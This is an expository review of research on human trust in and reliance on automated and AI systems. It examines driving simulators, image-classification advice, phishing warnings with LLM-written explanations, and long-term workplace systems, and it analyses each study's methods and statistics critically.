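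An honest explanation might even lower initial trust, because it has to mention the system's weaknesses. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) tested this in a driving simulator with 47 people, who supervised an automated car that could overtake on the motorway. Before a practice drive, about half of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop at the roadside. They then experienced such a malfunction during the drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions, and they had no malfunction during practice.

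Before the main drive, the informed group rated their trust at 5.19 out of 7, and the others rated theirs at 5.33. This difference is far from significant, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 points lower trust in the informed group to about 0.4 points higher. Telling users about malfunctions may therefore leave their initial trust intact, though a moderate loss remains possible.

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) measured reliance instead of trust ratings. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar-looking animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions, participants saw only a machine-learning model's recommendation. For others, they also had four short videos, which were optional in one condition and required in another. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy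 on similar images, and its output for the images in question.

When the videos were compulsory, participants agreed with the recommendation more often than when they saw only the recommendation. The increase was 3.7 percentage points for animals and 8 points for crowds. When the videos were optional, the increases were 2.2 and 2.8 points. Only the 8-point increase was significant.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that all four kinds of information raised trust, by which they mean agreement with the model. They base this on comparing answers from people who had watched a particular video with answers from people who had not. Agreement was higher after each of the four videos, but participants chose whether to watch the optional ones. Someone who is unsure of an answer may be more inclined both to watch a video and to follow the model, even if the video has no effect.

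An explanation read before use may affect people's reliance on a system only briefly. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, gave 294 people one of two introductions to an aid that helped them separate live cartridges from empty casings. One was meant to give them a good understanding of the aid and the other a poor one. The aid was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. On average, people settled into a steady level of reliance by about the 15th of 49 trials. An explanation would have much effect after that only if it changed the level at which they settled.

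Porter and Fealing conclude that understanding a good system is the key to maintaining trust in it. However, their main listed results concern the aid's accuracy and how people's reliance on it changed over time, not the difference between the two introductions. Participants also rated their understanding of the aid and its performance in a questionnaire. Their final scores did not correlate with how much they relied on the aid, so a person can feel that she understands a system without using it more.

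### Trust after an error or a surprise

In the soldier-detection studies, the students initially thought highly of the aid, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Dzindolet and colleagues found that this explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

The same explanation could therefore improve or worsen calibration. It counteracted the excessive distrust of students who had given up on a reliable aid after a few errors, but it also weakened the justified distrust of students whose aid was unreliable.

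An explanation can be a sound reason to forgive an error if it shows that a good system would have made the same one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds that the aid is good, after an error = odds before the error × (error rate of a good aid ÷ error rate of a poor aid)

Suppose a student thinks her aid is nine times as likely to be good as poor. Good aids err on 5 per cent of slides and poor ones on 40 per cent. A single error reduces the odds that her aid is good from 9 to about 1.1, so she should now consider it almost as likely to be poor as good. But suppose she knows that the slide showed a bush shaped like a crouching man, and that both good and poor aids mistake such bushes for soldiers 80 per cent of the time. The odds then stay at 9, because a good aid was as likely as a poor one to make that error.

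This reasoning applies only to slides with such bushes. A student who has heard about the bushes may excuse every error, including errors on slides of open grass, which a good aid would rarely make. This is one way an explanation could raise trust in an unreliable aid.

The driving experiments show that the loss of trust can be short-lived. In an earlier study by Kraus et al., all 31 participants experienced a malfunction during practice but received no explanation of its cause. The table gives average trust for participants in both studies whose car malfunctioned during the main drive.

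| What participants knew beforehand | People | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction in practice, no explanation (earlier study) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| No malfunction in practice, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction in practice, with explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dropped by about half a point or more in the two groups without an explanation, and by less than a tenth of a point in the group with one. Kraus et al. tested each group's drop separately and did not test whether the drops differed, but the pattern is consistent with the explanation having helped.

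In the later study, the same people had both the practice malfunction and the explanation, so the benefit could have come from the malfunction instead. The earlier study makes that less likely, because its participants had also experienced a malfunction in practice and their trust still fell when another occurred. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in other ways, such as the game participants played while the car drove, but it suggests that knowing the cause of the malfunction mattered.

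Drivers who were given no explanation also regained their trust within one overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the later study, the informed and uninformed drivers whose car had malfunctioned rated their trust almost equally, at 5.90 and 5.96. If people keep using a system that mostly works, the explanation only prevents a brief drop in trust. It could matter more where users can switch the system off after the first failure, before their trust recovers. These drivers had little reason to do that.

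### A robot that leaves the planned route

A system can also lose trust without making a mistake, by doing something its user did not expect. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly university students, who accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission. Participants had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter delivery and count suspicious barrels on the way. In a training mission, the robot followed the planned route across a bridge. In the actual mission, it turned off the route before the river came into view.

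The robot gave half of the participants spoken updates throughout, and at the turn it told them that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. It said nothing to the others. The team then either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or missed the delivery because the riverbed had turned to quicksand.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The two groups' ratings did not differ during training, so updates added no detectable trust while the robot behaved as expected. Directly after the unexpected turn, participants rated the robot that had explained itself 1.2 points higher than the silent one. Trust in the silent robot had fallen, while trust in the other had stayed stable.

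The explanation was the same whether the robot was about to succeed or fail, so it could not help participants predict the outcome. It protected trust in a good decision for half of the participants who heard it and in a bad decision for the other half. At that point, participants could not see the river and had to rely on what the robot told them about the river's condition.

After the mission, success raised trust and failure lowered it, leaving a gap of 1.6 points. Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to soften the effect of failure but found no sign of this. The explaining robot still scored 0.8 points higher on average than the silent one, and there was no sign that this advantage vanished when the stated reason turned out to be partly wrong. These averages imply that a silent robot that succeeded scored about 0.8 points higher than an explaining robot that failed, though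 this difference was not significant. Once participants knew the result, it seems to have affected their trust more than the explanation did.

The silent robot lacked a voice as well as an explanation, which Kox and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They argue that the voice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because having a voice made no difference during training. However, people may care about a voice mainly when something odd happens, because silence is alarming then. A third robot that announced the turn without giving a reason would have separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the explanation.

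The updates did not detectably increase participants' workload or make them worse at counting barrels. Participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it, so the updates' effect on reliance is unknown.

### Telling right advice from wrong

An explanation that makes people follow all advice more often, right or wrong, does not help them judge which advice is right. A simple measure of this ability is the share of right advice a person follows minus the share of wrong advice she follows, which can be calculated from the experiment by Suresh and colleagues. For each task, the table compares people who saw the model's recommendations (with or without videos) to people who answered the same kind of question without seeing the recommendations.

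| Task | Recommendations | Answers matching right ones | Answers matching wrong ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Hidden | 59.4% | 42.0% | 17.4 points |
| Animals | Shown | 90.7% | 78.1% | 12.6 points |
| Crowds | Hidden | 72.3% | 28.6% | 43.7 points |
| Crowds | Shown | 90.4% | 64.6% | 25.8 points |

People were fairly good at comparing crowds on their own, but they used this skill much less when they saw a recommendation. Because the researchers had chosen the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, participants answered fewer crowd questions correctly with recommendations (about 63 per cent) than without them (about 72 per cent).

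In ordinary use, the same behaviour could still pay off. Recommendations make people more accurate overall if the model is right more often than

loss from wrong advice ÷ (loss from wrong advice + gain from right advice)

For crowds, people lost 36 percentage points of accuracy when the model was wrong and gained 18 when it was right, so the model has to be right about two thirds of the time for its advice to help overall. For animals, where people had more to gain, 54 per cent is enough. The models were right on 72 to 93 per cent of the images in the researchers' larger test sets, so following them would probably have helped outside the experiment. People who are better at a task have less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice.

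The videos did not improve accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. One of them should have been able to, because it showed the model's output for the images in question. The researchers had chosen half of the wrong recommendations to contain a warning sign, such as a dark or blurry crowd photograph or an animal for which the model gave both answers low and nearly equal probabilities. People rejected these recommendations more often than other wrong ones (28 per cent compared with 15 for animals, and 41 per cent compared with 30 for crowds). The video does not explain this difference, because people who watched it followed such recommendations more on average.

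Knowledge may change how people use this information. Suresh and colleagues tested participants on logic, mathematics and machine learning. After watching the video about the model's output, participants weak in mathematics tended to follow a dubious recommendation more, while those who were strong in mathematics and knew at least some machine learning tended to follow it less. The pattern held in both tasks, but only two of the ten comparisons were significant, so it needs confirmation. One possible explanation is that people weak in mathematics took the numbers as a sign of quality, as many of Lai and Tan's participants apparently did with a stated accuracy.

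Participants' opinions of their own knowledge would have been a poor guide to who needed help. More low scorers in machine learning called themselves experts than medium or high scorers did.

Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. Suresh and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw which facts the model used and how much weight it gave each one did not follow its predictions more closely than those who saw only the predictions, but they were less able to correct the model when it was badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. Someone busy studying the weights may overlook that an apartment is unusual and so miss the model's mistake.

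Suresh and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians trusted a diagnostic aid more when it came with detailed explanations, even when its suggestions were wrong. In another study, even fake information made people agree with a model more. But other research they cite found that too much information can reduce trust, particularly when a prediction contradicts what the user expected.

### Describing the method or describing the failures

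A user cannot tell which of a model's answers are wrong just from knowing how it works in general. Explaining when the model fails is more promising. Suppose one slide in five contains a man-shaped bush, and an aid is right on 40 per cent of those slides and 95 per cent of the others. A student who always follows the aid will be right 84 per cent of the time. If she knows that the aid does badly on slides with these bushes and judges those slides herself, with 70 per cent accuracy, she will be right 90 per cent of the time overall.

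She can do this only if she recognises the dangerous slides. The drivers in the study by Kraus et al. knew that large white surfaces could cause malfunctions, which might have helped them judge when to watch the road more closely. But the researchers measured whether the explanation preserved trust, and a driver can still trust the system after a malfunction without having learned to anticipate the next one. In the soldier-detection studies, explaining why the aid might err increased reliance even where this was unwarranted, so naming a weakness is evidently not enough to ensure that people rely on the aid appropriately.

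### Explanations in phishing warnings

A warning about a suspicious email can explain exactly what is wrong with that email, so it is a good way to test whether specific explanations help. The 2025 experiment *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* compared several kinds of explanation among 750 people who believed they were testing a new email program. They read 14 emails, including two phishing emails and one genuine email that the system had supposedly flagged by mistake. Clicking a link in any of these three opened a warning with an explanation.

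Feature-based explanations pointed to a suspicious detail in the email, such as a link whose text didn't match its destination. Counterfactual explanations described what would have made the email safe, such as a link whose text did match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, two language models released in 2024, wrote both kinds, and experts had written an additional set of feature-based ones.

Users who can tell good warnings from bad ones should turn back from the phishing sites and continue to the genuine one. With the language models' explanations, they continued after the following shares of warnings:

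| Explanation | Phishing emails | Genuine email |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Neither kind of explanation did much to help people recognise the false alarm. With feature-based explanations, they were three percentage points more likely to continue to the genuine site than to a phishing site, and with counterfactual ones they were two points less likely. No difference between the two styles was significant.

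People who saw counterfactual explanations were, if anything, slightly more likely to let a mistaken warning stop them from clicking on the genuine email. The researchers count a higher share of clicks on that email as better, so by their own standard the figures point the other way from the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, counterfactual explanations reduced false positives.

Clearer wording did not protect people better. Participants found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts', but with its feature-based explanations they continued to phishing sites about as often as to the genuine site (after 14.6 and 14.4 per cent of warnings, respectively). Ratings of trust in the warnings did not differ detectably between the groups.

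Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation, so the results do not show what explanations add. An earlier study by Greco and colleagues, which supplied the expert-written warnings, compared warnings with and without explanations. Explanations improved people's understanding of the threat and, when the warning appeared after they had opened the email, made them less likely to continue to the suspicious site. This is evidence that explaining a warning increases reliance on it, which is desirable when the email really is phishing.

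The false alarm shows why greater reliance can be a problem. The genuine email contained a link whose text did not match its destination, so an explanation could point to a real detail and still support a wrong conclusion. The researchers excluded two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Llama 3.2, because they could not get either one to produce an explanation for this email. A warning without its usual explanation might have given users a reason to doubt it, but the experiment did not include such a warning.

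## House search, invoices and freight: trust over days, months and years

The people who read those phishing warnings used the email program only once, and most participants in the other experiments also used their system for a single session. An hour is long enough to show that a rating or an error changes trust, but not whether a first impression has faded a week later or how colleagues' opinions affect trust once people depend on a system for their work. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after a session, so they can't tell whether the effects last.

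### Three house searches in a week

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches on a housing website, looking for the one house out of 12 that met all of a fictional tenant's requirements. They earned 25 pence for each correct house. They could look through the houses themselves or ask an "intelligent system", which suggested one. They could then submit its suggestion at once or check the house's details against the requirements to find out whether the system was right.

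Within a session, the system was either right both times or wrong both times. Three sessions allow eight sequences of right and wrong sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each. Participants heard no opinions about the system, so the experiment shows how long the effect of a first direct experience lasts but can't show the same for hearsay.

Trust ratings fell whenever a session in which the system was wrong followed one in which it was right. When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after each of those two. The researchers had expected a bad start to prevent this. They suggest that people may forgive early mistakes if a system seems to be learning.

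Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions matter. Among people who had only one right session, those who had it first reported more trust on average than those who had it last. Among people with two right sessions, the order made no detectable difference.

These averages cover all three sessions, so they are a poor test of whether the first session carries special weight. Suppose trust starts at 4 and moves halfway towards 6 after a right session and halfway towards 2 after a wrong one. If only the first session is right, the ratings are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, with an average of 3.75. If only the last is right, they are 3, 2.5 and 4.25, with an average of 3.25. The first group has the higher average because a right first session raises all three ratings, while a right last session raises only one. This happens even though the first session gets no special weight and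 the first group ends with lower trust.

The published usage figures allow a better test. The table shows how many people asked for help in the first search of the third session, before they knew whether the system would be right that day.

| Earlier session | System had been right | System had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 67 of 101 (66%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |
| Second session | 72 of 103 (70%) | 52 of 98 (53%) |

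The first session made a difference of about nine percentage points, or 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The second made a difference of 17 points, or 2.5 standard errors. The first impression may have lasted, but there is clearer evidence that the more recent experience had an effect.

A good start also led people to rely on the system too much. In the second session, people whose system had been right in the first submitted 27 of the 75 wrong suggestions they looked at, while people whose system had been wrong submitted only 4 of 52. This overreliance seems to have been brief. In the third session, people whose system had been right in the second submitted only 6 of 70 wrong suggestions, perhaps because they had learned to check.

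The researchers also conclude that trust develops slowly. This was true when the system's accuracy stayed the same, since a second wrong session in a row tended to lower trust only a little further. But when accuracy changed, a single session changed trust considerably.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across its studies, early experience sometimes anchored people's behaviour, so they relied too much or too little on a system for a while after its performance changed. People also tolerated errors more as they got to know a system, which helped trust recover, though not always appropriately.

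### An invoice system over eleven months

In August 2020, a public university in Germany replaced its paper invoices with an electronic system. Staff had been sending invoices from office to office by internal mail, and each took an average of 10.5 days to process. In the first five months of the new system, the average fell to 2.3 days. Researchers surveyed staff about a month before the launch, shortly after first use, and five and ten months after launch. Of the 1,176 employees who had to use the system, 313 answered at least one survey.

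Before the launch, when staff had not yet used the system, their average trust in it was 3.9 out of 7. They had heard about it through emails and the staff portal. The university had also trained some employees half a year earlier and asked them to share what they knew with colleagues. Initial trust may therefore have been based partly on indirect information, but the researchers did not record what each person had heard.

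Trust rose by about a third of a point between the first two surveys, changed little over the next five months, and then rose again during a period when the university held extra training. The researchers think the training may have helped, but they had no comparison group that went without it.

They also tested what predicted trust at each point. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations higher trust was when a predictor was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same. A dash means the predictor was not significant.

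| Predictor | Before launch | After first use | After five months | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition to trust technology | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| Usability | not asked | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reliability | not asked | 0.22 | 0.30 | – |
| Credibility of the information | not asked | – | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Ability of the people responsible | not asked | – | – | 0.19 |
| Availability of support | not asked | – | – | – |

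After ten months, reliability was no longer significant, but the credibility of the information and the ability of the people in charge had become significant. Support never became significant, although one might expect it to replace reliability once people depend on a system.

Even these changes are uncertain. The researchers found significant declines for general disposition and usability, but no significant change for reliability, credibility or ability. One would expect the decline for disposition if people rely on their general attitude to technology until they have better information.

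The social factors predicted trust better when the researchers left the system's properties out of the analysis. In that analysis, the ability of the people responsible and employees' say in decisions about the system predicted trust at all three points after the launch. Neither factor is a colleague's opinion of the system, though employees may well have heard from colleagues how competent those people were.

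Staff did not differ detectably in how fast their trust grew, and its growth was unrelated to their initial trust. This suggests that initial differences can last, with people who began with less trust still having less ten months later. However, some people give lower ratings whatever they are rating, which would produce the same pattern.

The researchers measured reliance by asking how often staff still copied and printed invoices, which the system had made unnecessary. In the first two surveys after the launch, staff who trusted the system more had given up more of the old routine. After ten months, this link was no longer detectable, perhaps because the new routine had become a habit. How people use a system after a year may therefore be a poor measure of how much they trust it.

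Everyone had to use this system, so even staff who distrusted it gained experience that could change their minds. This helps explain why trust rose, but it also makes the finding harder to generalise to systems that people can refuse to use. The researchers did not compare trust with how often the system made mistakes, so it is unclear whether the rise made trust better calibrated. Faster processing is a real benefit, but it does not show that the system was accurate.

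### Incidents that people remember

The invoice study covered one system in one organisation. Thielsch et al. (2018), in *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace*, interviewed 30 professionals from different organisations, who described 57 incidents in which they had trusted a system at work and 54 in which they had distrusted one. The systems held data on subjects such as products, customers and patients.

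Reliability was the most common theme, appearing in 25 per cent of the reasons for trust and 52 per cent of the reasons for distrust. Other people, such as those who enter the data, made up 12 per cent of the reasons for trust and 29 per cent of those for distrust. In these cases, colleagues affected trust through their work on the system, not through what they said about it. At least one interviewee mentioned hearsay, a lunchtime conversation in which a superior had made it clear that the organisation was introducing the system with care.

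Thielsch et al. then surveyed 179 people, of whom 109 recalled an incident of trust and 70 an incident of distrust. When the researchers tested groups of factors separately, support, having a say in decisions and the ability of the people involved each predicted trust. In a single analysis of all the significant factors, only reliability (coefficient 0.50) and credibility (0.34) still predicted trust. The coefficients for those three social factors fell to 0.06 or less.

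Other people may matter more than this result suggests. A technician who fixes faults quickly makes a system more reliable, so an analysis that holds reliability constant removes much of what the technician contributes. Similarly, if a colleague's praise makes the figures on the screen seem more believable, its effect will show up as an effect of credibility. Respondents rated the system's reliability and credibility themselves, and those ratings can reflect hearsay as well as experience.

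Credibility in this sense is also close to face validity. The respondents rated how believable the information was, and someone who can't check a customer's payment history can judge only whether it looks right. The link between credibility and trust therefore doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

The interviews suggested that a single major malfunction could make people reject a system they had relied on blindly. But in the survey, people who recalled an incident of distrust did not report using the system detectably less afterwards than people who recalled an incident of trust. Both groups said they were more or less obliged to use it, with averages of about 6.1 out of 7. A visible error can reduce users' trust for a while in the laboratory, but people at work may lose trust and still use the system because they have no other way to do the job.

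The survey asked people to recall an incident and then rate the system, their performance and their stress in one sitting. Someone annoyed by the memory may rate everything more negatively, which would exaggerate the connections between the ratings. People also recall incidents selectively. Of the incidents of distrust, 19 per cent were more than a year old, compared with 7 per cent of the incidents of trust.

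### Planning freight with a system that keeps changing

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) covers a much longer period. The researchers interviewed logistics professionals, including truck drivers, about an AI planning system that some of them had used since it was introduced several years earlier. The freight company DB Schenker supported the study.

The experts had come to trust the system even though they could point out its faults. For example, a planner who knows that the system allows too little time for unloading at one warehouse can add half an hour there and accept the rest of the plan. After years of use, a person's trust can be much more specific than a single rating suggests.

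This also helps to explain why good performance was not enough. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the experts' trust because they made the system harder to understand and control. An update can improve a system but leave its users' trust less well calibrated. If the developers correct the unloading time without telling the planner, his extra half hour makes the plan worse. He also has less evidence about the new version. If a system has been right in 90 per cent of 400 plans, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but it rises to about 13 if an update means that only the last 20 plans count.

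The other reason has little to do with trust in the system. To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts sometimes overrode decisions they could have accepted as correct. For example, an efficient plan might give the same driver the worst shift three days in a row. A planner might change it while fully believing that the original would have saved time. Counting only the overrides would suggest that he relies on the system too little, although his trust may be well calibrated and his decision sensible.

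Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found something similar among craft workers who overruled an AI system. The workers considered things that they could see or otherwise sense on the spot but the system could not. They also acted on motives central to their craft that a calculation of efficiency would leave out.

The logistics experts learned from direct experience what the system could and could not do, and concern for colleagues gave them a reason not to follow it. Colleagues played a different role in the drone experiment, where teammates told each other how much they trusted a drone. The logistics findings do not show whether a colleague's praise or complaints changed anyone's trust after years of use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* reports that the experts' long-term trust also depended on their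 interpersonal values, which are not information about how well a system works.

Interviews about several years of work rely on memory too. Records of behaviour avoid this problem. In *Trust under Pressure*, Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025) used such records to study food-delivery drivers whose platform had introduced an AI system to assign orders. The system reduced accident rates by 60 per cent, but drivers who had an accident while using it were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it.

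A driver can't see the accidents a system helped her avoid, so her own experience of an accident can turn her against a system that makes her safer. Long experience may protect against this, as the counting model of trust in drones would predict. But drivers chose how much to use the system, so those with the most experience may have liked it best from the start.

### People who drop out of the data

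The same selection problem affects every study of long use. Imagine 100 employees, half of whom rate their trust at 5 and half at 3, for an average of 4. If half of the sceptics stop answering, the average rises to 4.3 even though no one has changed their mind. The first rise in the invoice study was about this large.

The invoice researchers used a statistical method that allows for missing answers, and found that people with and without missing answers did not differ significantly in age, technical competence or general disposition to trust technology. These checks make it less likely that dropout explains the rise. But the researchers had no later ratings from the people who stopped answering, so they can't rule out that those people stopped because they had lost trust in this particular system.

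In the house-search experiment, 52 of the 255 people who started did not complete all three sessions. Another 26 completed them without ever asking the system for help. Tolmeijer and colleagues reasonably left these 26 out of the trust analysis because they had no experience to rate, but this also excluded anyone who avoided the system out of distrust. The logistics experts had all stayed with their system for a long time, so we may learn little from their accounts about people who gave up on it or changed jobs.

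None of these researchers randomised what people heard about a system, either. Tolmeijer and colleagues randomised the system's accuracy, so their results are the best evidence here about cause and effect, but they gave nobody a favourable or unfavourable report of it. In the workplace studies, employees who heard good things may also have had better training or a version of the system that suited their job.

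An employer could separate these influences by randomly choosing who hears a favourable report before a launch, then following everyone for a year, including those who stop using the system. Because colleagues talk, it would have to assign whole departments instead of individuals. An organisation with 20 departments would then have only 20 units to compare, however many people worked in each.
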